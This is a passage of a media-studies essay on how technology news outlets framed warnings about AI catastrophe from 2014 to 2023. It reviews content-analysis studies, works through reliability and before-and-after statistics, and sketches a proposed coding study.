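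Andreessen explained the politics of AI risk with an economist's idea about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if governments licensed a few large companies and kept out start-ups. In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among enemy ideas and claims that slowing AI down costs lives. TechCrunch responded with the headline "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?"

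Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that licensing would burden, so his own test applies to him. But others also accused AI companies of seeking regulation for their own benefit. TechSpot had already reported the claim that Altman wanted regulation "to stifle rivals' innovation". Two weeks before signing the statement, Altman had proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. In the autumn Ng accused large technology companies of promoting the extinction story to bring in rules that would hurt open-source competitors, and LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, of lobbying for the same purpose. Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

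The charge of commercial self-interest fits some documents better than others. The pause letter would have stopped the leading laboratories while they were ahead, and The Decoder noted that nobody from OpenAI had signed it at first. A pause might have suited Musk, who was setting up his own AI company, though FLI maintained that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The extinction statement asked for nothing specific, so a chief executive could sign it without committing to anything, whether out of sincerity or calculation. Hinton had given up his job to speak, and Bengio worked at a university, so the commercial explanation fits them poorly.

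A narrower version of the charge has better support. In June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to soften parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. A company can ask for rules on future superintelligence while resisting rules on the product it sells today. Gizmodo made this case in its own voice in an article about the year's warnings. Its writer redirected attention to misinformation, biased algorithms and unemployment, but accepted that an existential threat was theoretically possible, and called it the concern "the AI business wants you to focus on", partly "because it's worth considering".

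Academic critics made a related case. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published by the magazine Noema in July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argued that focusing on extinction in the distant future could keep people from dealing with AI's dangers now and distract them from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and colleagues at Google DeepMind had signed the statement, so the company had employees on both sides. Fortune (2023) reported the same month that AI experts were playing down the nightmare scenario, but that two of the three "godfathers" of AI took it seriously. The third, LeCun, had told the BBC that fears of a takeover were "preposterously ridiculous".

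### Bletchley and the OpenAI board

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. Reporters could now quote a version of the worry from a diplomatic text without deciding whether they believed it.

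Before the summit, Wired's "The UK Lists Top Nightmare AI Scenarios Ahead of Its Big Tech Summit" relayed a government paper on the risks. Another Wired article, "Britain's Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess", reported the views of people in the field who thought Sunak had chosen the wrong subject. More than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Speaking in London on the first day, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, redirecting the summit's word from the survival of humanity to harm to one person. Sunak closed the event by interviewing Musk on stage, and Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job.

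Two weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had returned and most of the directors who removed him had gone. The board had given no details, and many commentators explained the dismissal as an attempt by doomers on the board to stop a man who was moving too fast. Two of the directors had links to effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI risk, and the company's charter put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. Karen Hao, who had described the company's commitments and secrecy for MIT Technology Review in 2020, co-wrote The Atlantic's account of its internal divisions.

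On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q* that they feared could threaten humanity. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. In MIT Technology Review's "Unpacking the hype around OpenAI's rumored new Q* model", sources thought the work probably concerned mathematics at a schoolchild's level and was no sign of imminent superintelligence. As with the Facebook chatbots in 2017, trade reporters corrected a frightening story within days.

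Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI just before Altman's return, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, including about the company's safety processes, and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

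## What counts of articles show across the decade

Most trade headlines about Musk's gift in 2015 made a joke of it, while nearly all those about the extinction statement relayed the warning. These are only a few headlines about two events, and editors published thousands of articles about AI in the years between, so finding out what was typical requires counting. The LessWrong commenter did this on a small scale by looking for Terminator pictures in 16 stories about the Cambridge centre. Academics use content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of features in a defined set of texts, and several teams have included technology publications. None of them set out to measure how articles treated the fear of catastrophe, so their figures are only indirect evidence of it.

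### How to code a stance

A search for "artificial intelligence" misses articles that use only the abbreviation, but a search for "AI" brings in unrelated ones. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, left the abbreviation out of their search because it matched things like writers' initials. They still found 2,594 articles in eight newspapers from four countries, then discarded about a thousand that mentioned AI only in passing.

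For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho found 2,485 articles from 2009 to 2018 and read 399, sampling each year and newspaper in proportion to its output. This gives a fair picture of the whole period but a poor one of its early years, because the sample has only ten articles from 2014, when Hawking and Musk gave their first warnings, compared with 142 from 2018.

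The coders also need a written rule clear enough that two people working independently will give an article the same code. For the five stances, they could ask these questions about the headline in a fixed order: whether it raises the subject of catastrophe, whether it contains a joke, whether it argues against the worry or for other concerns, and whose warning it is. The order settles mixed cases. Engadget's line about AI "going full Skynet", for example, counts as mockery even though it also reports what Musk did. Coders give the picture and the text separate codes.

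Two coders then work through the same articles without consulting each other. The share of articles on which they agree is a misleading score, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar who devised it. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

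The expected disagreement is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095.

Suppose that two coders apply the rule to ten invented headlines.

| Headline | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Relay | Relay |
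| 4 | Relay | Mockery |
| 5, 6, 7 | Mockery | Mockery |
| 8 | Dismissal | Dismissal |
| 9 | Redirection | Redirection |
| 10 | Adoption | Relay |

The coders disagree on two of the ten headlines, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Headline 4 might have "Terminator" in quotation marks, as a SiliconANGLE headline did in 2012. Headline 10 might be as ambiguous as Bova's "Terrifying".

The expected disagreement is the chance that two codes drawn at random from the 20, without replacement, differ. The codes are eight relay, seven mockery, two dismissal, two redirection and one adoption. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to draw one code and then another. Relay matches relay in 8 × 7 = 56 of them, mockery matches mockery in 7 × 6 = 42, dismissal and redirection add 2 matches each, and the single adoption code adds none. That makes 102 matches and 278 mismatches, so the expected disagreement is 278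 ÷ 380, or about 0.73. With an observed disagreement of 0.2, alpha is 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.73), which is also about 0.73. By a common convention, researchers rely on an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from values down to about 0.67, so these coders need a clearer rule or more practice.

Lopsided data lower alpha sharply. Suppose the coders again agree on eight of ten headlines, but all eight are relay, and each coder finds one case of adoption that the other codes as relay. The bag now holds 18 relay codes and two adoption codes. Two random draws would differ in only 72 cases out of 380, or 0.19, which is slightly less often than the coders differed, so alpha falls to about −0.06. The coders agree 80 percent of the time but have shown no ability to tell adoption from relay. A study of headlines about the 2023 extinction statement would have this problem, and its designers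 would have to add enough unusual articles to test whether coders can recognise them.

A high alpha doesn't mean the coding rule is good. Two coders could agree to count every "too dangerous" headline about GPT-2 as a warning of catastrophe when it isn't one. A high alpha is also hard to reach when the categories call for judgement. Zai and colleagues trained eleven coders to sort passages into six frames, tested them three times and adjusted the instructions between tests. The coders reached 0.70 on a measure similar to alpha.

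### Ten technology outlets

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) appears to be the largest count confined to technology outlets. It covers 22,230 articles, up to July 2024, from the AI sections of ten sites: CNET, Computerworld, Engadget, Gizmodo, Hackaday, IEEE Spectrum, Mashable, TechCrunch, The Verge and Wired. TechCrunch contributed the most articles. The study began with 50 popular sites and kept those with a dedicated AI section, at least 500,000 followers and pages its software could read. These criteria excluded Ars Technica, ZDNet, VentureBeat, The Next Web, TechRadar and MIT Technology Review.

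| Period | Articles | Articles per month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2015 | 824 | 7 |
| January 2016 to October 2022 | 12,851 | 160 |
| November 2022 to July 2024 | 8,555 | 400 |

The researchers divided the period at two jumps, in January 2016 and November 2022. The 2016 jump appears much larger, but an article could enter the collection only if its site had filed it under AI. A site that created an AI section, or began to use one regularly, would therefore have produced a jump without publishing more articles. The researchers describe a spike in "AI-tagged" articles. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Se-dol can hardly have caused the jump, since it came two months later. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, avoided the tagging problem by searching four outlets by keyword, and found a steadier rise. Their number of AI articles nearly quadrupled between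 2010 and 2015 and kept rising until 2018.

The later jump is probably real, because the AI sections were well established by then, but its date is odd. The researchers attribute it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. They also attribute to ChatGPT a 226 percent rise in the prominence of language technology between January and November of that year, though nearly all of that rise came before the release. The number of articles clearly increased after ChatGPT, but some of the growth the researchers attribute to it must have had another cause.

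The researchers scored the tone of the articles with a language model trained on about 58 million tweets. The model estimates how likely a passage is to be negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers averaged its estimates across each article. Coverage was generally more positive than negative. The positive share was lowest in 2017, the year of Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg, when it roughly equalled the negative share. The two shares were level again in January 2023 and then diverged. In April 2023, most of the text in the average article scored as positive.

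FLI had published the pause letter on 29 March. If these scores measured worry, technology sites would have become more cheerful about AI in the weeks after they reported its warning about losing control of civilisation. That is possible, since the same sites were also announcing new chatbots nearly every day, and an enthusiastic product story can offset a grim one in an average. But some of the changes in the scores are hard to believe. The average article went from 67 percent positive in April 2024 to more than half negative three months later.

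The researchers identified subjects with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that sorts words that tend to occur together into a fixed number of groups. They read the 50 most common words in each group and chose a label, such as "investment" for a group that included "startup", "funding" and "round". They ran the method separately on each period and settled on 12 groups for the earliest and 14 for each of the others. "Machine learning" appeared in all three periods. "Business and investment" was the most frequent subject after November 2022, and "governance and regulation" became much more prominent. "Future/philosophy", where an article about superintelligence would fit most naturally, disappeared after the early years.

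No group in any period corresponds to loss of control. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the growth of "governance and regulation" may reflect more discussion of how to control AI. That is possible, but articles about privacy law or the European Union's AI Act would fall into the same group. The lack of a group for loss of control doesn't show that the ten outlets ignored catastrophe. With 14 groups for 8,555 articles, a subject gets its own group only if hundreds of articles share a distinctive vocabulary, and a story about the pause letter shares most of its words with any other story about OpenAI. The researchers also counted an article as about a subject only if at least a quarter of its words belonged to that subject, so a paragraph about extinction near the end of a product review would not count.

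### Killer robots and "existential risk"

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched a much larger collection for particular phrases. Using the news database LexisNexis, it found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI among 7.9 million that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. It then looked for four frames: AI as a contest between rivals, as an economic gold rush, as the end of work, and as "killer robots".

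Only 3,207 of the AI articles, 2.6 percent, used any of the four frames. The contest between rivals was the most common, appearing in 1,702 articles. Killer robots appeared in 480, about one AI article in 260. As a share of AI articles, killer robots peaked in 2015, when they were almost as common as the contest frame, but by 2020 they were the rarest of the four.

To explain the 2015 peak, Imbrie and colleagues point to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons that was especially active that year. The peak could also reflect the influence of Hawking, Musk and FLI's first open letter, and the search terms don't separate the two explanations. An article counted if it mentioned AI along with any of a list of terms that included "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" and "slaughterbots", but also "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". The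 names in the articles suggest a mixture, since Musk was the person mentioned most often in the killer-robots articles and the Department of Defense was the government body mentioned most often. The search patterns are public, so someone with access to the database could rerun them without the weapons terms.

Imbrie and colleagues also left "terminator", the most common joke, off their list of search terms because it brought in too many irrelevant results, though the word still appeared in 71 of the 480 articles.

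The decline in share after 2015 partly reflects growth in the total number of AI articles. In 2020 the team counted 96 killer-robots articles, a fifth of all those it found over the nine years, but they made up only 0.2 percent of that year's AI articles. Judging by the published percentages, nearly half of the whole collection dates from 2020. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 percent of the AI articles. A surge in announcements about AI software would lower the share of every frightening frame even if journalists wrote about killer robots as often as before.

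The search probably also missed many articles. The team checked by reading 250 AI articles and found six that should have counted for one of the frames but didn't. If those 250 are typical of the roughly 122,000 articles in which the search found no frame, it missed around 2,900, almost as many as it caught.

Imbrie and colleagues list the sources that used the frames most often, which allows a rough comparison of trade titles with a newspaper.

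| Source | Uses of all four frames | Uses of "killer robots" | Killer robots as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 312 | 121 | 39% |
| Wired | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| CIO | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| ZDNet | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| PR Newswire | 671 | 27 | 4% |

Wired's mix of AI coverage resembles that of The New York Times far more than that of the two IT titles, CIO and ZDNet, which mostly wrote about AI as a contest. This fits the difference in readership, because corporate technology buyers have more use for news about rival suppliers than about autonomous weapons. The table doesn't show what share of each outlet's AI coverage dealt with killer robots, because the team did not publish AI article totals for Wired, CIO or ZDNet. For The New York Times, the share works out at about 3 percent. The Verge and MIT Technology Review are missing because LexisNexis did not carry them.

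On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched Nexis, a database from the same company, for articles that contained the phrase "existential risk" and mentioned AI. She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear upturn from around 2017. This is compatible with CSET's peak in 2015 because Imbrie and colleagues measured a share of AI articles, while Nerlich measured a total, which can rise even as the share falls.

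The wording of the search may account for part of the upturn. In 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and Hawking spoke of "the end of the human race", but an article that quoted only those remarks would not match "existential risk". In July 2017 Musk told the governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk" for civilisation, and every article that quoted the phrase entered the count. The search would also count articles that use the term for climate change or nuclear war and mention AI only in passing. It shows that a specialist term spread through the news, but the worry had already appeared there in other words.

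### Technology outlets beside newspapers

Nguyen and Hekman compared technology publications with general newspapers, using 3,098 articles about AI from January 2010 to May 2021: 694 from Wired, 701 from Gizmodo, 1,249 from The Guardian and 454 from The New York Times. They scored each article's tone by how close its words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative words.

| Outlet | Average tone (higher is more positive) |
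|---|---|
| Gizmodo | 0.32 |
| Wired | 0.08 |
| The Guardian | −0.02 |
| The New York Times | −0.15 |

The two technology outlets were more positive than the two newspapers, and coverage in all four combined became more critical over time. The differences are small. Scores within each outlet typically varied by about 1 in either direction, and the gap between Wired and The Guardian is about a tenth of that. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the newspapers' left-leaning politics may make them more critical of technology companies, and warn that more conservative papers might score differently.

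The larger study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, also conflicts with Nguyen and Hekman on Gizmodo. It has Gizmodo as the outlet with more negative than positive text, while they rank it as the most positive of their four. Gizmodo may have become more negative about AI after May 2021, when Nguyen and Hekman stopped collecting articles, or the two teams may have picked different kinds of article. One or both programs may also have misread Gizmodo's sarcasm. A claim that a particular outlet was "positive about AI" depends heavily on the software used to score it. Earlier studies disagree too. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reviews some that found growing criticism and others that found decades of mostly favourable coverage.

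Reporters move between technology outlets and newspapers, so a sharp division between the two would be misleading. Nguyen and Hekman found that Cade Metz, who covered Musk's feud with Zuckerberg for The New York Times in 2018, had written close to 200 articles about AI for that paper and Wired.

From a preliminary reading of 180 articles, Nguyen and Hekman drew up four "data risks" and a list of phrases that signal each. Data bias appeared in 931 of the 3,098 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in 279. References to these risks increased, which is consistent with the turn to present harms in 2017 and 2018. The list, which they acknowledge is incomplete, has no entry for loss of control or extinction. An article on Musk's remark about summoning a demon would therefore count as having no risks unless it also mentioned privacy, prejudice, hacking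 or fake news.

Nguyen and Hekman checked their software by having two people code 210 articles by hand, with an alpha of 0.82. This good result means that people and software could recognise the four risks reliably, but the check did not cover any other risk. Some of the missing articles are probably in "Robots in Culture", the largest of the 14 groups into which the software sorted the collection, with 691 articles. Its leading words are "robot", "show", "science" and "fiction", so the software could easily have grouped a report on a warning with television reviews if the report opened with Skynet.

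Researchers have measured fear of AI catastrophe more directly in newspapers than in the trade press. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, "threat" was the main subject of 34 of the 399 articles, and newspapers discussed threats to human existence in vaguer terms than job losses, misuse or privacy. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) puts existential risks at 6.7 percent of North American coverage and 9 percent of European coverage, while broader risks to society made up 50.9 percent in North America. Among 240 British news articles about generative AI from 2023, Graves-Sandriman found words for an existential threat in 12.1 percent and words for misinformation in 21.3 percent. These studies cover different years and use different definitions, so the rising percentages don't show a trend, but in all three catastrophe was a minority subject in newspapers.

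*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which sorts articles by type of risk, could provide the closest matching figure for technology outlets. Its sample includes 435 articles from Wired and 347 from Mashable, enough to compare with the newspapers in the same collection. But that figure would count articles that raise the danger of AI catastrophe, which could include both jokes about Skynet and sober warnings.

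### Tone, topic and stance

Tone is the general mood of a text, and stance is a position on something in particular. In political science, Bestvater and Monroe argue in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that researchers who score documents from negative to positive often really want to know what the writer thinks of a given target. Tone and stance differ in several headlines from 2015 and 2016. "Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You" mentions murder but is a joke. Robohub's headline about keeping AI "beneficial" sounds pleasant but relays a worry. Etzioni's title in MIT Technology Review included the words "No" and "Threat", but he wrote the article to calm people down.

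To measure the size of the problem, Zai and colleagues coded the same newspaper coverage by hand and by machine. The results were fairly similar on subject matter. In both, the most common frame was progress, meaning the usefulness or harmfulness of AI in everyday life, with 35.5 percent of the total by hand and 29.6 percent by machine. But within that frame, the human coders found mostly favourable positions and the software found mostly unfavourable ones, because it classified combinations of words without their context. For example, an article about a program that detects cancer may report good news but contain many negative words.

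The software also often misidentified who was speaking. Hand coding attributed 62.6 percent of the frames to journalists and 3.2 percent to politicians, while the software attributed 14.6 percent to journalists and 32.8 percent to politicians. It looked for named people, and reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. Errors this large would ruin a count of stances, because relay and adoption differ only in whether the warning belongs to somebody else or to the publication.

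Topics and frames need to be separated for a similar reason. Chuan and colleagues define a topic as the manifest subject of an article and a frame as the perspective through which a writer presents it. Superintelligence is a topic, and Wired's writers could present it as a joke, a distraction or an emergency. By these definitions, many counts of "frames" are counts of topics. Graves-Sandriman fairly criticizes Nguyen and Hekman for this, since groups such as "A.I. Weapons" and "A.I. & Healthcare" identify a subject but not the writer's perspective on it. Nguyen and Hekman's tables are still good evidence of which subjects Wired and Gizmodo covered.

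French researchers have come closest to separating the fear of catastrophe from competing concerns about AI. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* describes two kinds of criticism in a large set of press articles. One concerns the algorithms people already use, and its vocabulary is bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship. The other concerns robots and AI as autonomous things. Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithms*, call the two critique and prophecy. This resembles the division between redirection and the worry itself, but a journalist can write about biased algorithms for years without arguing that anyone should stop worrying about superintelligence. The two fears about autonomous machines, superintelligence and weapons, are also mixed together again. Crépel and Cardon trace the revival of the prophetic strand to a 2015 open letter about existential risks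 signed by Musk, Hawking, Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, but those four names belong to the July letter against autonomous weapons.

### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have coded the technology trade press's stance on AI catastrophe for the whole of 2014 to 2023, though several come close. Horvathova's dissertation on how British news media portrayed AI as an existential risk is a close reading of selected articles, none from the trade press. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) offers an index of "AI anxiety" in newspaper headlines, but it measures several kinds of fear. Comparisons of coverage before and after ChatGPT count words for danger, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports more references to "AI risks" without specifying which risks.

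The missing study could start from twelve trade publications, including IT titles such as The Register, startup blogs such as TechCrunch and magazines such as Wired. Researchers would draw a random sample of each outlet's AI articles from each year to measure how often fears of catastrophe came up. They would find the articles by searching the whole site for keywords, so that changes in tagging don't matter. Most of those articles would have nothing to do with catastrophe, so the researchers would also need a targeted search for ones that do. The search terms would have to include "extinction", "human race", "superintelligence", "Skynet" and "Terminator" as well as "existential risk", and coders would remove irrelevant results.

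A sample of 20 relevant articles per outlet per year would total 2,400, with as many from 2014 as from 2023 where enough exist. Proportional sampling would run into the same difficulty with the early years that Chuan and colleagues had. With 240 articles a year, an estimate that 10 percent adopted the worry would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A sample that size could detect a change from 5 to 20 percent but not one from 8 to 12 percent.

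Two coders would separately code each article's headline, picture, opening and remaining text. They would also record whether a staff writer or an outsider wrote the article, which source supplied the warning and which danger it concerned, with autonomous weapons as a separate category. They would read the articles in random order to reduce the influence of their expectations about years such as 2015 or 2023, and calculate alpha for each feature and for early and late years separately. Language models can now follow a written coding rule without special training, so they could do most of the reading. People would still have to code several hundred articles by hand, including extra articles that adopt or dismiss warnings, to learn whether the models can tell who is voicing a warning.

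The researchers would also have to find the original versions of the articles, because editors sometimes change headlines after publication. MIT Technology Review changed Etzioni's, so a coder who opened that page today would be coding the revised headline.

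## Did the framing follow new AI systems or expert warnings?

If new AI systems changed how the trade press wrote about catastrophe, the change should appear soon after a powerful release, whether or not anyone famous comments on it. Reporters would try the system, find that it did more than they expected, and start to treat a much stronger one as a real possibility. If warnings changed the framing, the change should come within days of a speech, a letter or a resignation, even when no new system has come out. A release would make little difference until somebody well known called the system dangerous.

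The number of articles about AI and their stance may have different causes. A popular product could lead to many more articles without changing the share that mention extinction, and an expert warning could raise that share even if the total hardly changes.

When a prominent expert such as Hinton warns about AI, articles that relay warnings increase almost by definition, because any report of the warning is one. Researchers would learn more by testing whether other articles change too, for example whether a reporter who reviews a chatbot in June mentions loss of control because of a letter published in March. They could do this by setting aside every article about the warning itself and checking whether the rest changed. No published study seems to have done so.

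### A before-and-after model

Suppose that a researcher counts the articles in which an outlet mentions AI catastrophe each month, and wants to know whether an event changed the number. The simplest useful model is:

y = a + b·t + c·D + e

Here y is the number of articles in month t, counted from the month of the event (t = 0). D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. In the month of the event, a is the number of articles the outlet would have published without the event. The trend b is the number of articles it gains each month, c is the jump at the event, and e is random variation.

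In an invented example, the outlet publishes 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 such articles in the six months before the event, and 42, 44, 46, 48, 50 and 52 in the six months that begin with it. The outlet was already adding two articles a month, so on that trend it would have published 22 in the month of the event. It published 42, a jump of 20. The six-month averages, 15 and 47, differ by 32, but 12 of that difference comes from the trend.

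*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used crowd workers' ratings of 30 years of New York Times articles about AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Anyone who only compared the newspaper's pessimistic articles from 2013 with those from 2015 would have credited Hawking and Musk with growth that began years before their warnings.

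The model breaks down when a release and a warning arrive together. The researcher now needs two jumps:

y = a + b·t + r·R + w·W + e

R changes from 0 to 1 in the month of the release, and W in the month of the warning. If both happen in the same month, R and W are equal in every month, so the researcher can estimate only the sum r + w. A sum of 20 could mean that the release added 20 articles and the warning none, that the warning added 20 and the release none, or that the release added 30 and the warning reduced the number by 10. Collecting more months doesn't help, because R and W are equal in those months too.

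The effects of a new system and a warning are hard to separate for GPT-2, because OpenAI announced the system and its dangers in the same post. They are nearly as hard to separate in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on the 14th and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on the 29th. Weekly article counts would show the two events about two weeks apart, but that helps only if a release has its whole effect at once. Coverage of ChatGPT took about two months to climb.

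### Events that came alone

The most useful events for separating the two are releases without a prominent warning and warnings without a release. The table's volume figures for 2016 and 2020 come from *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, which counted coverage on ten technology sites, and the ChatGPT figure comes from CJR. The last column is based on small sets of articles and headlines.

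| Date | Event | Release or warning | Change in volume | Change in stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2014 | Hawking and Musk speak about AI | Warnings, no major release | Already rising | Relay and mockery |
| January 2015 | FLI's first letter, then Musk's gift | Warnings, no major release | Already rising | Relay of the letter, mockery of the gift |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Se-dol | Release, few prominent warnings | Jump in January, two months before the match | TechRadar moves to adoption; others change little |
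| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Release and warning together | No separate count | "Too dangerous" headlines, but about misuse |
| May to July 2020 | GPT-3 | Release, few prominent warnings | 2020 was the low point of 2016 to 2022 | Little about catastrophe |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Release | Steep rise in January and February 2023 | No catastrophe in the first headlines |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter | Warning, 15 days after GPT-4 | Already high | Relay, mostly in the openings |
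| 1 May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Warning | Already high | Relay |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Warning, no major release that week | Already high | Relay in nearly all trade headlines |

AlphaGo and GPT-3 suggest that an impressive system is not enough to make the trade press discuss catastrophe. Both surprised researchers, yet few trade writers raised the subject. The evidence from the volume of coverage is weaker. The pandemic dominated the news in 2020, so a low count for that year is a poor measure of how excited reporters were by GPT-3. AlphaGo also has two possible dates, because DeepMind had announced an earlier win, over the European champion, on 27 January 2016, and a researcher who can choose an event's date can often find a jump in coverage to match it.

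Anyone could use ChatGPT, whereas developers had to apply for access to GPT-3. Comparing the two suggests that the volume of coverage depended more on public access than on what the systems could do. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, a look back from July 2026, also says that coverage did not surge immediately but rose sharply in 2023. The extra articles were mostly about products, schools, jobs and the odd behaviour of Bing's chatbot. Catastrophe became a regular subject only after the pause letter, two months after the volume of coverage had risen.

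Warnings alone, however, don't explain why editors joked about Musk's gift in 2015 but soberly relayed the extinction statement in 2023, since neither coincided with a major release. ChatGPT may have made the fear more believable by 2023, but editors had also relayed FLI's first letter without jokes nearly eight years before ChatGPT. This suggests that their stance depended at least partly on whether a warning came from one billionaire or a long list of scientists. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 statement was almost entirely about extinction, which the 2015 letter did not mention.

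By the end of May 2023, reporters were also viewing new warnings in light of earlier ones. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced the extinction statement as "yet another warning" and then turned immediately to the pause letter. Popular Science also linked the two, in an article that dismissed the statement as hype. Some reporters gave this second letter in two months less credence than the first, which suggests that each new warning did not add the same amount of alarm.

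### Studies of the news before and after ChatGPT

Three studies have compared news coverage before and after an AI release or tracked when coverage peaked. All three cover general news, so they offer only indirect evidence about the trade press.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, Forbes and The Times of India. The articles ran from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's release. Software labelled the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences about AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles, which makes it much narrower than the framing of a news story. The verb "warn", for example, belongs to the Warning frame, in which a speaker tells somebody about a danger.

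The sites published 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month after it. The share with at least one frame related to danger, a group that also covers crime, weapons and deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The number of such articles therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of that growth came from the sites publishing 6.4 times as many articles, since the share rose by a factor of only 1.2. Readers would have met far more frightening stories about AI even if no reporter had changed how they wrote. Part of the rise in the share may also have come from articles mentioning AI more often, an average of 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, which gave them more chances to include a word like "risk".

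The kinds of danger described changed more than the amount. The Warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames. Two of the researchers' annotators read 200 sentences with danger frames from each half of the year. AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13 or 16 percent of the sentences, depending on the annotator, to about 30 percent. That group would include fear of catastrophe, but also any loose reference to "the risks of AI", and the researchers attribute much of the overall change to fraud and other misuse of chatbots.

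This is good evidence that general news became more worried between 2022 and 2023, but poor evidence about why. The "after" half ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first day's reports of the extinction statement. The study does not attribute the change to ChatGPT. Its articles are dated, so someone could plot the Warning frame month by month. If the frame had already tripled by February, ChatGPT's release would be a better explanation than the pause letter. The letter would be the better explanation if the frame stayed flat until the last days of March.

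*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* covers a longer period. It sorts 24,827 English-language articles about language models by subject, drawn from 703 outlets and published between January 2018 and November 2023. Articles on companies' technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google announced Bard and Microsoft launched the new Bing. Articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, which the paper links to a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. Hinton had announced his departure three days before that meeting, so either event or both could have caused the surge. Releases and policy debates therefore seem to have increased different kinds of coverage, which fits the split between volume and stance in the table.

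Software classified 66 percent of these articles as neutral and 28 percent as positive, which leaves about 6 percent negative. That is surprisingly few negative articles for the year of the extinction statement, but press-release services such as PR Newswire supplied a large part of the American articles, and companies are unlikely to warn of human extinction in press releases.

Paluch's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came closest to running the before-and-after model. Paluch registered the hypotheses and methods in advance, then compared articles from the 30 days before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The sample was 14,752 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 American outlets. Software scored each article's tone from the words in it.

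Paluch's model adds a term, d·t·D, which lets the trend in tone change at the event. The main tests concerned d, the size of that change after a release. Only GPT-3 had a reliable effect. Tone was roughly steady before its release and fell by 0.028 standard deviations a day afterwards, or about 0.84 over 30 days. From 2018 to 2024, tone fell by only 0.031 a year, so the drop in the month after GPT-3 would equal some 27 years of the normal decline and must have been temporary.

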